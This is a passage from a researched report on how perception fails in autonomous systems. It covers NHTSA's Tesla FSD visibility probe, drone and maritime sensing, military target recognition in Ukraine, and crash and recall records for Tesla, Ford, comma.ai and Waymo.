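A second NHTSA investigation concerns the opposite error. It covers Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. When Tesla began removing radar, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

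NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), the summary that closed this stage, counts nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

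The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported that crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This implies that the update would probably have made no difference to the other six, and it does not mean that the update would have prevented the three.

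Tesla also said in April 2025 that "direct photon counting" had eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. Working from raw pixel counts may preserve detail that ordinary picture processing discards, but it cannot recover detail from a saturated pixel or remove the random noise that stray light adds.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* notes that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. NHTSA said its concern applied to both the original and updated versions of Tesla's degradation detection system, and it added six more incidents for analysis. It also said crashes may have gone unreported because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for them.

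NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, contains 24 requests. Several concern measurements needed to judge whether a monitor is useful. NHTSA wants to know how many true and false alarms the system produced in testing and where Tesla set the threshold. It also wants the time from the first appearance of fog or glare to its detection, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to the moment FSD hands control back. Another request covers every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether it caused more real hazards to go undetected.

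NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Making the alert less noticeable might be a sensible response to frequent false alarms, but it also makes drivers more likely to miss a valid warning. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle.

NHTSA's request that attracted the most attention was for all records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using only cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss. The document is not public, so this is a guess from its title.

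Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 5 August it asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the questions, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and false braking. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the agency typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean finishing this one by September 2027.

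Outsiders may never see much of the evidence. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one of Tesla's earlier replies has no public version. In March 2026, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) sought to keep data on eight reported incidents private.

The public documents are good evidence that the monitor can fail in ordinary glare and dust, but they do not show how often it does. NHTSA started from crashes, so its count omits drives on which the system gave a timely warning or the driver noticed the fog first. Estimating a failure rate would require knowing how many hours FSD spent in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage, which would help, but total mileage does not show how much of the driving was in fog.

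### What a vehicle can do after an alarm

Slowing down is usually the first response, because a car that can detect obstacles only at short range can still drive safely if it can stop within that range. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, the highest safe speed is

*v* = −3 + √(9 + 12*d*),

in metres per second, where *d* is the range in metres. A range of 40 metres allows 43 miles per hour and a range of 20 metres allows 29.

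Slowing down then creates a risk of being hit from behind. Suppose the car slows to 29 miles per hour on a motorway, and a human driver approaches from behind at 67. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at the same rate, they need a gap of about 50 metres to avoid a collision. If fog hides the slower car until it is 40 metres away, they will hit it. Hazard lights and a gradual slowdown reduce this risk but do not remove it.

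Stopping completely makes the difference in speed from surrounding traffic even larger. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that two fatal crashes in the United States involved Teslas standing in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so it is unclear whether perception had anything to do with them. Pulling over is safer if there is a hard shoulder, but the car has to find it and change lanes with the same impaired sensors. A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a woman along the road while trying to pull over.

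Handing control to a person works only if the person is ready. A driver who needs four seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake covers 80 metres in that time at 45 miles per hour. An alert immediately before a crash, as in NHTSA's cases, is therefore almost useless. In dense fog, a driver may see no better than the camera, although in glare people can shade their eyes or move their heads. A driverless car can call a remote operator, but the operator sees only delayed pictures from the same obstructed cameras.

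The remaining option is to leave, or never enter, conditions outside the operational design domain. If the domain excludes fog, a fleet can keep its cars parked when fog is forecast, but this strands passengers. Fog can also form during a trip. A car that meets a fog bank 2 kilometres before the next motorway exit must drive through fog for more than two and a half minutes to reach the exit at 29 miles per hour. The car must therefore be able to drive for a short time outside its operational design domain.

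In graceful degradation, a vehicle gives up some functions and keeps those it needs to reach safety. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a design for this with two monitors, one that checks the perception system's function and one that checks for anomalies. Older designs of this kind mostly protected conventional control systems, whose faults are easier to define than a neural network's mistakes.

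### What ISO 21448 requires of developers

ISO 21448, *Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2022), covers sensors that work as designed but cannot cope with the conditions. If a camera cannot show a lorry against a low sun, the camera's limitation is, in the standard's terms, a functional insufficiency and the sun is a triggering condition. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who trusts an assistance system too much and stops watching the road.

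Developers must specify what the system is supposed to do and where, then identify the hazards and look for limitations in the system and triggering conditions that could lead to them. If the risk is too high, they must change the design. For glare, they might add a sensor, lower the permitted speed, improve the warning or exclude driving into a low sun. They then test the system in known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones, for example through long road tests and randomised simulation. After release, they must keep watching for new hazards, which is difficult if the company's data cannot be searched consistently for events such as crashes in fog.

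The standard requires developers to choose and justify their own criteria, rather than prescribing a set of sensors or a single acceptable accident rate. Two companies can therefore both follow it and release systems with quite different abilities in fog.

Proving that a monitor meets a criterion takes a lot of driving. Suppose a company accepts one undetected loss of visibility per 10,000 hours. At exactly that rate, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*T*/10,000), which falls to 5% at about 30,000 hours. The company would need roughly 30,000 hours without a single event to be 95% confident. If one minute in 1,000 is degraded, only 30 of those hours test the monitor's ability to recognise poor visibility. Testers could collect 30 such hours in a few weeks by seeking out fog, dust and low sun, but these hours would be an adequate substitute only if the conditions were as varied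 and severe as those customers will meet.

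## Drones, vessels and off-road robots

Roads make perception easier for a car. They have a regular surface, painted lines and traffic rules that make other vehicles fairly predictable, and companies have mapped many of them in detail. Drones, boats and off-road robots have few of these aids. A small drone also cannot carry a robotaxi's lidars, radars and cameras, so it often depends on a single camera.

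Training data are scarcer too, especially for military vehicles. In *Rapid abstract perception to enable tactical unmanned system operations*, Buerger, Parikh and colleagues warn that a military robot may not have the vast amounts of data that driverless cars learn from about their surroundings. In war, an opponent also hides real objects and builds fake ones.

### How height and angle change an object

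Suppose a drone hovers at 100 metres with a camera that has a 60° horizontal field of view and produces images 3,840 pixels wide. If the camera points straight down, a standing person appears as a blob of head and shoulders about 17 pixels wide and 10 deep. If the camera tilts up to 30° below the horizontal, a person in the middle of the picture is 200 metres away and appears as a strip about 8 pixels wide and 24 tall. The two shapes have little in common, and a drone can switch between the views in seconds.

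Detectors designed for ordinary photographs do much worse on pictures from drones. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, a 2025 survey, reports that one well-known detector scored 50% lower on VisDrone, a large collection of drone pictures, than on photographs taken from the ground. Another scored 30% lower on a collection of pictures of tiny, distant people. The collections also differ in how crowded the scenes are and what kinds of objects they contain, so the viewpoint may not explain the whole drop.

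In *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise*, Ye, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of camera height and angle separately. They photographed streets, ports and villages from three heights, with the camera either tilted or pointing straight down, and tested 22 detectors. The table shows the average precision for each view, averaged over all 22 detectors.

| Height | Tilted 30° below the horizontal | Straight down |
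|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 39.1 | 43.3 |
| 60 m | 38.8 | 45.7 |
| 100 m | 32.6 | 44.3 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that performance generally falls with height, but their results show this only for the tilted camera. With the camera pointing down, 14 of the 22 detectors scored higher at 100 metres than at 30. When the camera is tilted, its line of sight at the centre of the picture is twice as long as when it points down, and nearby objects can hide those behind them.

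The overhead view was the harder one in UAVDT, a collection of drone videos of traffic. *Language-guided Learning for Object Detection Tackling Multiple Variations in Aerial Images* (2025) compares a new detector, LANGO, with older ones, including GANet from 2020.

| Average precision for vehicles | GANet | LANGO |
|---|---|---|
| Low altitude | 58.2 | 71.9 |
| High altitude | 26.2 | 31.2 |
| Side view | 54.4 | 69.7 |
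| Overhead view | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Day | 52.4 | 65.8 |
| Night | 58.4 | 75.6 |
| Fog | 30.8 | 37.2 |

Training data may explain why the results for overhead views differ between the two collections. Kiefer, Messmer and Zell (2021), in *Diminishing Domain Bias by Leveraging Domain Labels in Object Detection on UAVs*, found no labelled objects in UAVDT's training set that were seen from both high up and directly overhead. Ye and colleagues' collection includes that view. Overhead cars are probably hard to recognise only for detectors trained on few examples of them.

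LANGO improved on GANet in every condition, but its gains were largest in the easy ones. It gained 14 points at low altitude and 5 at high altitude, so its high-altitude score is 43% of its low-altitude score, compared with 45% for GANet. Some of the drop at high altitude is due to the scoring rule. UAVDT requires an overlap of 0.7, so a box 10 pixels wide fails if it is shifted sideways by 2 pixels, while a box 40 pixels wide passes even if it is shifted by 7. The night scores are higher than the day scores, presumably because the night scenes were simpler, so differences other than fog may also affect the fog scores.

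### Unfamiliar weather and rare views

LANGO trained on pictures from a mixture of conditions, whereas *FlyAwareV2* (2025) trained a model only on simulated clear-weather scenes and tested how well it labelled each pixel of real drone pictures. The model's overlap score was 48.7% on clear days, 37.4% in rain, 21.3% at night and 12.9% in fog.

Three detectors meant to find missing people lost at most 11% of their recall in simulated rain but all of it in simulated low light, according to *AegisBench* (2026). An earlier robustness test based on the same collection of pictures covered fog, snow, ice and motion blur but not low light, so a rescue team that relied on it would have had no warning about searches after sunset.

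Drones have one advantage over cars, because they can measure some of the conditions that confuse their detectors. A barometer or satellite receiver gives the drone's height, and the camera mount gives the viewing angle. Kiefer and colleagues used this information to switch between specialised versions of a detector. All versions share the early layers, which find edges and simple patterns, but each has its own copy of the later layers, trained further on one condition, such as high altitude or night. Only one copy runs at a time, so the extra copies don't slow the detector.

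This improved detection on several datasets, but each copy still needs training examples. In VisDrone's training set, only about 1% of the labelled objects are seen at night from high altitude and overhead, compared with about 33% by day from low altitude and at an angle. A barometer also cannot detect fog.

*Delving into Robust Object Detection from Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2019) took the opposite approach, training a network to produce features that reveal as little as possible about height, angle and weather. The network scored 47.9 on UAVDT, against LANGO's 58.6. Kiefer and colleagues criticise this kind of training as slow and unstable, and it also discards measurements the drone already collects.

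### At sea

A boat's camera has to find small, low objects against a constantly moving background. The figures here and for underwater vehicles are calculated from simple geometry and physics rather than measured in trials, so they indicate which failures to expect but not how often those failures happen.

Waves can hide a swimmer from a boat's camera, because the swimmer's head rises only about 25 centimetres above the water. Suppose the waves are 1 metre high and 20 metres apart, and the camera is 2 metres above the troughs. When the swimmer is in a trough, the nearest crest blocks the view unless the boat is within about 23 metres. Raising the camera to 6 metres on a mast would extend that range to about 77 metres. The swimmer reappears as each crest passes, but may be hidden for a second or more at a time, which is at least ten frames for a typical camera. A tracker like SORT, which deletes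 a track after one missed frame, would start a new track each time the swimmer reappeared.

The boat's own motion makes distances hard to judge. On flat water, software can estimate an object's distance from how far below the horizon it appears:

distance = camera height ÷ tan(angle below the horizon).

From a camera 2 metres above the water, a buoy 100 metres away appears 1.15° below the horizon. If the software misjudges the boat's pitch by half a degree, it will place the buoy at 70 or 177 metres, depending on the direction of the error. Measuring the angle from the visible horizon avoids this error, but haze or a coastline can hide the horizon.

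Sunlight reflected off the water causes false detections. A wave face tilted by 10° turns the reflected light by 20°, so a rough sea spreads the sun's reflection into a wide band of flashes that saturate the camera. Each flash is brief, so a tracker that waits for several detections will reject many of them, but it may also reject a buoy that appears only between waves. Spray blurs the lens and returns lidar echoes, much as it does behind a lorry.

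Radar can penetrate most of this, but waves also return echoes. An operator or a program can raise the detection threshold to filter out the waves, but this may also filter out a small plastic boat.

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, reports that Ukraine's naval drones have pushed back a much stronger fleet. The study describes such vessels as radio-controlled, so their success is little evidence of how well machine perception works at sea.

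### Under water

Turbid water reduces the contrast of camera images as fog does, but over a much shorter distance. Contrast fell to 5% at 150 metres in the fog described earlier, and would fall that far at 3 metres in water that weakens it 50 times as fast. A vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres in two seconds. Lamps help in the dark, but suspended particles scatter their light back into the camera.

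Underwater vehicles therefore often use sonar, which times echoes. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in water, so an echo from 75 metres away takes a tenth of a second to return. Sonar's resolution follows the same rule as radar's. At 500 kilohertz the wavelength is 3 millimetres, and an array 20 centimetres wide can separate objects about 0.9° apart, or 75 centimetres at a range of 50 metres. Lower-frequency sound travels further but gives a coarser picture.

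Sonar images also contain grainy noise called speckle. The echo at each point combines echoes from many stones or grains of sand, which reinforce or cancel one another more or less at random. The resulting variation is about as large as the average signal. A louder pulse doesn't help, because it strengthens the signal and the speckle equally. Averaging 16 independent pulses reduces the variation to a quarter, but at a range of 75 metres that takes 1.6 seconds, during which the vehicle moves 2.4 metres.

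Height changes an object's appearance here as well. Operators and classifiers often recognise something on the seabed by its acoustic shadow, whose length is

object height × distance ÷ (sonar height − object height).

When a sonar is 5 metres above the seabed, an object half a metre tall and 20 metres away casts a shadow 2.2 metres long. When the sonar is 10 metres up, the shadow is only 1.1 metres long. A classifier trained on images from one height could therefore fail at another, for much the same reason as a drone's classifier.

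### Grass, dust and mud

The National Research Council reported in 2002 that the US Army expected its ground robots to make 70% to 85% of their journeys on roads. Steering along a good road was fairly reliable by then. In 1995 a camera system called RALPH steered a van for 2,796 of 2,850 miles across the United States, while a person controlled the speed. It followed lane markings, oil stains or any other pattern running parallel to the road.

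Tracks through open country rarely have such patterns. One program recognised jungle roads by their colour, because the hue of the red mud changed little between sun and shadow. It worked in varied light and weather, but only on red roads.

An off-road vehicle must decide which objects are obstacles. The council describes a robot that took an erratic path through an open field because it treated every clump of grass as an obstacle. Its software judged objects by shape, and a clump of grass can have the same height and width as a rock. Ignoring grass would also be unsafe, because it can hide a rock, a stump or a ditch.

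Lidar can sometimes distinguish a rock from the grass around it, because pulses stop at the rock's surface but at many different depths in the grass. If half the pulses get through each 35 centimetres of grass, a rock that would intercept 100 pulses in the open would return about 14 echoes from one metre inside the grass and two from two metres inside. The vehicle may have to get close before it receives enough echoes to recognise the rock.

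Colour outside the visible range is another clue. Buerger and colleagues cite an off-road vehicle that distinguished bushes from boulders by detecting chlorophyll with a camera sensitive to two bands of light. Leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared, so software can calculate

(infrared − red) ÷ (infrared + red).

A leaf that reflects 50% of the infrared and 5% of the red scores 0.82, and a rock that reflects 30% and 25% scores 0.09. Dry grass scores closer to the rock because it contains little chlorophyll, while a mossy boulder may score closer to the leaf.

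Mud and water cause the more dangerous error, because they can look like flat, open ground. Lidar measures the surface but not whether it will bear the vehicle's weight. Still water may also reflect the pulses away, leaving a gap in the data that a hole could also produce. Dust returns echoes as fog does, and it is often thickest where the vehicle needs to look, because that vehicle or the one ahead raises it. Radar penetrates dust better, but its images are too coarse to identify most small obstacles.

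### The Air Force test

In a well-known military example of brittleness, an experimental US Air Force program had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor looking at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down for several missiles. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said in 2021 that the program was "accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

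The 90% was the program's confidence, not a measured success rate, although people often retell the result as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. Simpson said the program had performed well under the original conditions but gave no figure. The article does not name either sensor, give the number of pictures in the test or define "accurate". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show which change caused the poor result. The original report describes only a test, but Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions".

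The example is still informative because Simpson had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure, and the result agrees with the measured losses in drone pictures. The gap between confidence and accuracy matters most, because an operator who saw only the scores would have no reason to doubt them. Simpson blamed the training data, and Cummings likewise attributed such brittleness to data with too many examples from one viewpoint and too few from others. Defense One adds that the military may have plenty of one type of data, such as overhead pictures, but very little of any other. It also notes that foreign missiles are harder to photograph than pedestrians.

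Maven is the Pentagon's system for finding targets in drone and satellite pictures. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The article gives no score for analysts in those conditions, so some of the drop may come from pictures that nobody could interpret. The Pentagon has expanded Maven since then, so the figures may not describe the current version.

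### Camouflage and decoys

Military drones often have to recognise targets that are deliberately disguised, which self-driving cars rarely have to do. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. His figure is an estimate rather than a test result, but a manufacturer has little reason to understate what its product can do. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more favourable. It states that recognition software counters camouflage and decoys that deceive the human eye, provided that developers keep updating it with new data.

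In June 2026, Russian vehicles began to appear with bold stripes meant to confuse drones. Todd Humphreys explains in the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the stripes make a vehicle look unlike the classifier's training pictures. He adds that any one pattern works only until developers retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of it, after which the army can repaint its vehicles. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the stripes reduce detection.

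Paint does not hide the heat from a ground robot's motors and batteries. Kostiuk and colleagues report that these parts show up clearly in thermal cameras and that hiding them would cost too much. A thermal camera can also expose a simple decoy, such as a plywood tank, because it has no warm engine. Buerger and colleagues recommend combining thermal cameras with other sensors, since decoys readily fool methods that rely on ordinary images. An opponent can respond by putting a heater in the decoy.

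Perception software also makes mistakes even when no opponent is interfering. Breaking Defense's *Industry Starts Work On Weapons That Can See; Autonomy Comes Next* reports that in a 2020 demonstration video from a drone camera, software marked a tree with the same kind of box as a person walking nearby. One image can't establish an error rate, but the company presumably chose the video to show its product at its best.

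### Machine-vision guidance in Ukraine

Most of the AI-guided drones in Ukraine rely on a pilot to find targets. Kostiuk and colleagues describe add-on modules, each with a camera and a small computer, that take over for the last few hundred metres. Once the pilot selects a target, the module keeps it in the centre of the picture and steers towards it. The simplest modules follow a patch of contrast and need no training. More advanced ones use a trained network to recognise the type of object, which helps them stay locked on when the target is partly hidden.

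NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight by the Ukrainian manufacturer The Fourth Law. A pilot selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt track, then let go of the controls, and the drone flew itself to the car. The company says the system can take over for the last 500 metres. The flight shows that the drone can follow a moving vehicle, but the manufacturer chose the field, the target and the weather, and NPR gives no hit rate.

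A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanised Brigade, whose unit tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly with vehicles moving over uneven ground. His unit may have tested a different or older module.

The most striking figure comes from DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025), which reports that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with The Fourth Law's module. The data are preliminary, and the article does not say how many attacks they cover. Even if the figure is right, it may reveal little about perception. Suppose jamming cuts the radio link in three quarters of attacks, and pilots hit 80% of the time when the link holds. Their overall hit rate is

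0.25 × 0.80 = 20%.

A module that also hits 80% of the time but does not need the link would raise the hit rate to 80% without being any better than a pilot at recognising or following a target. CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, but this figure has the same ambiguity because CSIS attributes the gain to less dependence on communications and on the pilot's skill. Trench Art likewise credits AI guidance mainly with letting drones hit targets after jamming has cut them off.

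CSIS reports that target recognition now works at an average of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres. At that distance, a tank 7 metres long is 4 pixels long in an image 640 pixels wide with a 60° field of view. In an image 3,840 pixels wide, it would be 23 pixels long. The claim is plausible with a higher-resolution camera or a narrower field of view, but a narrower view would make the target harder to find.

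A trial that isolated perception would record separately how often the module locked on to the chosen target, how often it lost the target or switched to something else, and how often the drone missed for other reasons. It would also record the light, the weather, and the target's movement and camouflage. None of the published figures from Ukraine is broken down this way.

### Failures that better vision would not fix

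Many failures of unmanned weapons have nothing to do with perception. Excalibur artillery shells steer by satellite navigation, and Russian jamming of the signal cut their accuracy from 70% to 6% during Ukraine's 2023 offensive, according to Kostiuk and colleagues.

On 28 February 2026, a US cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had selected the target. Air Force Times reports that, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings, the coordinates came from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. If so, the error lay in the target data and the failure to check them, and the missile would have hit the school even if its guidance had worked perfectly.

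Communication is the main limit on Ukraine's ground robots. Kostiuk and colleagues report that operators control most of them by hand or with partial automation, usually within line of sight. Jamming breaks the radio link, hills block it, and satellite terminals can lose their connection under trees. The robots also get stuck in rubble and wreckage that change from day to day.

Better perception could help with both problems, because a robot that recognised passable ground could keep moving after losing contact with its operator. But it would have to recognise that ground in dust and tall grass and without an accurate map, the conditions in which off-road perception is weakest.

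## Crashes, recalls and safety statistics on public roads

Nobody can yet say how often machine perception fails on public roads. A crash report records what a vehicle hit, but only the vehicle's own data can show whether its software had detected the object. Companies rarely publish those data, and most do not publish their vehicles' mileage. The public evidence is mainly a few well-investigated crashes, a growing number of recall filings, and detailed statistics from one company, Waymo.

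### Finding the stage that failed

With full logs, investigators can check whether the software detected an object, gave it the right label and position, predicted its movement correctly and planned a response that would have avoided it. The NTSB did this for the Tempe crash. Engineers can also correct one error in a recording, replay the rest and see whether the simulated car still crashes.

Without logs, a vehicle's behaviour can suggest whether an error lay in detection or in the response. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo recalled cars that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a higher-speed road, so the error there was in the response. An earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), concerned cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were flashing or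 its stop arm was out. These cars had presumably detected the bus, so the error was probably in the decision to move, although the software may also have stopped detecting the lights.

A car's display can also help distinguish perception errors from planning errors. NHTSA is investigating Teslas that ran red lights with FSD engaged, and some complaints involve cars that displayed the wrong signal. A car that shows green at a red light has probably misperceived the signal, while the fault is more likely in planning if the car shows red and drives on.

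NHTSA reviewed videos of crashes in Texas involving driverless technology from the company Avride, and grouped the failures by driving behaviour, such as changing lanes into another vehicle or not slowing for a stopped one. Video alone may not show whether perception failed. A car that hits a stopped vehicle may have missed it, or may have detected it and expected it to start moving, and the video could look the same in both cases.

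In *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, a presentation on self-driving safety, Cummings sorts California crash data from 2022 and 2023 into four categories: perception, planning, unexpected actions by others, and struck from behind. The last two can include crashes caused by perception errors, even though their names suggest a cause outside the software. If a car brakes for a false radar detection and the driver behind runs into it, the crash counts as struck from behind. A pedestrian's step into the road may be "unexpected" only because the software had labelled her as a post. Counting only the crashes under "perception" would therefore probably underestimate how many involve perception errors. Cummings concludes that testing and certification need much more effort.

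### What the public records leave out

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes involving driverless or driver-assistance systems. Companies must report a driver-assistance crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of impact and someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) calculates that Tesla has filed about 85% of these reports, nearly 4,000 crashes. Tesla drivers probably cover far more miles with assistance on, so Tesla's share does not show that its system is worse.

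Tesla has blacked out the description of the crash in 99.9% of its reports, along with the software version and whether the system was approved for that road. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none of their descriptions. Tesla's reports show the city, speed and time, but not whether the sun was shining into the camera. Journalists have matched some reports to local news stories. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the latest cases from one such investigation. A match shows that the system was reported as engaged, but it does not show that the system failed to detect anything.

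Manufacturers may not know about a crash. Ford learned of one death from a social media post two weeks later, and of a second fatal crash a month later when NTSB investigators called, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

The main gap in the data on driverless cars is mileage. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined 736 public-road crashes between 2021 and 2024 in which the automation was engaged, and judged that only 22% were serious enough that a person would have reported them to the police. These included 50 Cruise crashes and 10 from Zoox, another robotaxi company. Neither company published its mileage, so outsiders cannot tell whether those counts are high or low for the distance driven.

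### Lorries crossing the road

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a lorry's trailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. On 1 March 2019, a Model 3 did the same in Delray Beach, also in Florida. Both cars had Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, engaged and were travelling at around 70 miles per hour. Neither braked, and both drivers died.

Tesla said after the first crash that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. Low contrast is one of several plausible causes. A trailer crossing at right angles has almost no speed along the radar's line of sight, and its high side can resemble an overhead sign. Emergency braking systems of the time were also designed mainly to react to the backs of vehicles ahead, not to crossing traffic. In the second crash, the NTSB found that the car's vision system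 had not consistently detected and tracked the lorry.

The supplier Mobileye made the first car's vision system and Tesla made the second's, so an error in one trained network cannot explain both crashes. It is more likely that the situation itself was difficult, or that the designers had decided not to design for it. The NTSB attributed both crashes to the lorry drivers' failure to give way, combined with the car drivers' inattention and overreliance on Autopilot.

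### Stopped vehicles

In September 2026 NHTSA began investigating a comma.ai device that owners install in ordinary cars to add driver assistance. CarScoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* reports five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles, which injured 14 people, three of them fatally. More than 30,000 drivers in the United States use the company's technology.

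NHTSA suspects that the device did not adequately detect or respond to the other vehicles, so it is unclear whether perception failed. The agency describes the device as "powered on or engaged", so it may not have been controlling the car in some of the crashes. The drivers were supposed to be watching the road.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. In February 2024, a Ford hit a stationary car in San Antonio at 75 miles per hour, killing the stationary car's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stationary cars at 72 miles per hour, killing both of their drivers. The investigators found no braking or steering by the driver or the system before either impact.

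In both cases, a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stationary vehicle moments earlier and may have hidden it until then. Speeding made the Philadelphia crash harder to avoid. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, a car needs about 104 metres to stop from 72 miles per hour, but only 44 metres from the limit there of 45 miles per hour. The NTSB judged that Ford's collision avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary vehicle met at highway speed and at night.

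Yet the NTSB found that the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond, because of alcohol, possibly cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. An official finding that the driver should have responded does not show that the vehicle's perception system worked.

### Poles, gates and chains

Waymo recalled 672 cars in 2024 after one of them hit a utility pole in Phoenix. Waymo said the software had assigned the pole too low a "damage score", an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. The car had therefore detected something there but underestimated the harm of hitting it.

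The next recall is harder to interpret. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 cars and 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected the objects "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". (ADS stands for automated driving system.)

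The spacing of lidar beams makes missed detections plausible, at least for chains. If the beams are 0.2° apart, the gap between rows is about 10 centimetres at 30 metres, so a horizontal chain 2 centimetres thick can lie between two rows. The gap does not shrink to 2 centimetres until the car is 6 metres away, and a car can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 13 miles per hour or less. In practice a chain usually sags across several rows, and a camera may show it. But software that has learned to ignore thin objects such as twigs might also ignore a chain that the sensors had recorded.

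NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo in May 2024 after 22 reports of collisions and other unexpected behaviour. It closed the case in July 2025, citing both recalls, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). Waymo had finished updating its cars for gates and chains more than four months before it filed the recall for that fault, so a recall date does not reliably show when a fault existed.

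NHTSA can close an investigation without establishing that a car's perception is sound. After four crashes in which cars failed to detect posts or parked vehicles, it investigated a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car remotely (Carrier Management, 2025). The agency later closed the investigation because incidents were few and minor, but according to Electrek, it expressly did not rule out a defect.

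### Waymo and closed lanes

Waymo's most persistent public failure involves freeway roadworks. The table combines the accounts in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones |
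| 18 May | Seven cars near San Francisco drive between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates its software, and freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| Mid-November | California bars the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stops freeway trips nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second closed-lane recall, covering 4,488 cars |

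Waymo wrote that the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the closure signs, which suggests a perception failure. It attributed the May incidents to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The June update improved recognition of construction zones, made the cars slow down when they might be in one, and changed the priorities. The problem came back within four months, and by the end of November Waymo still had no remedy except to keep its cars off freeways.

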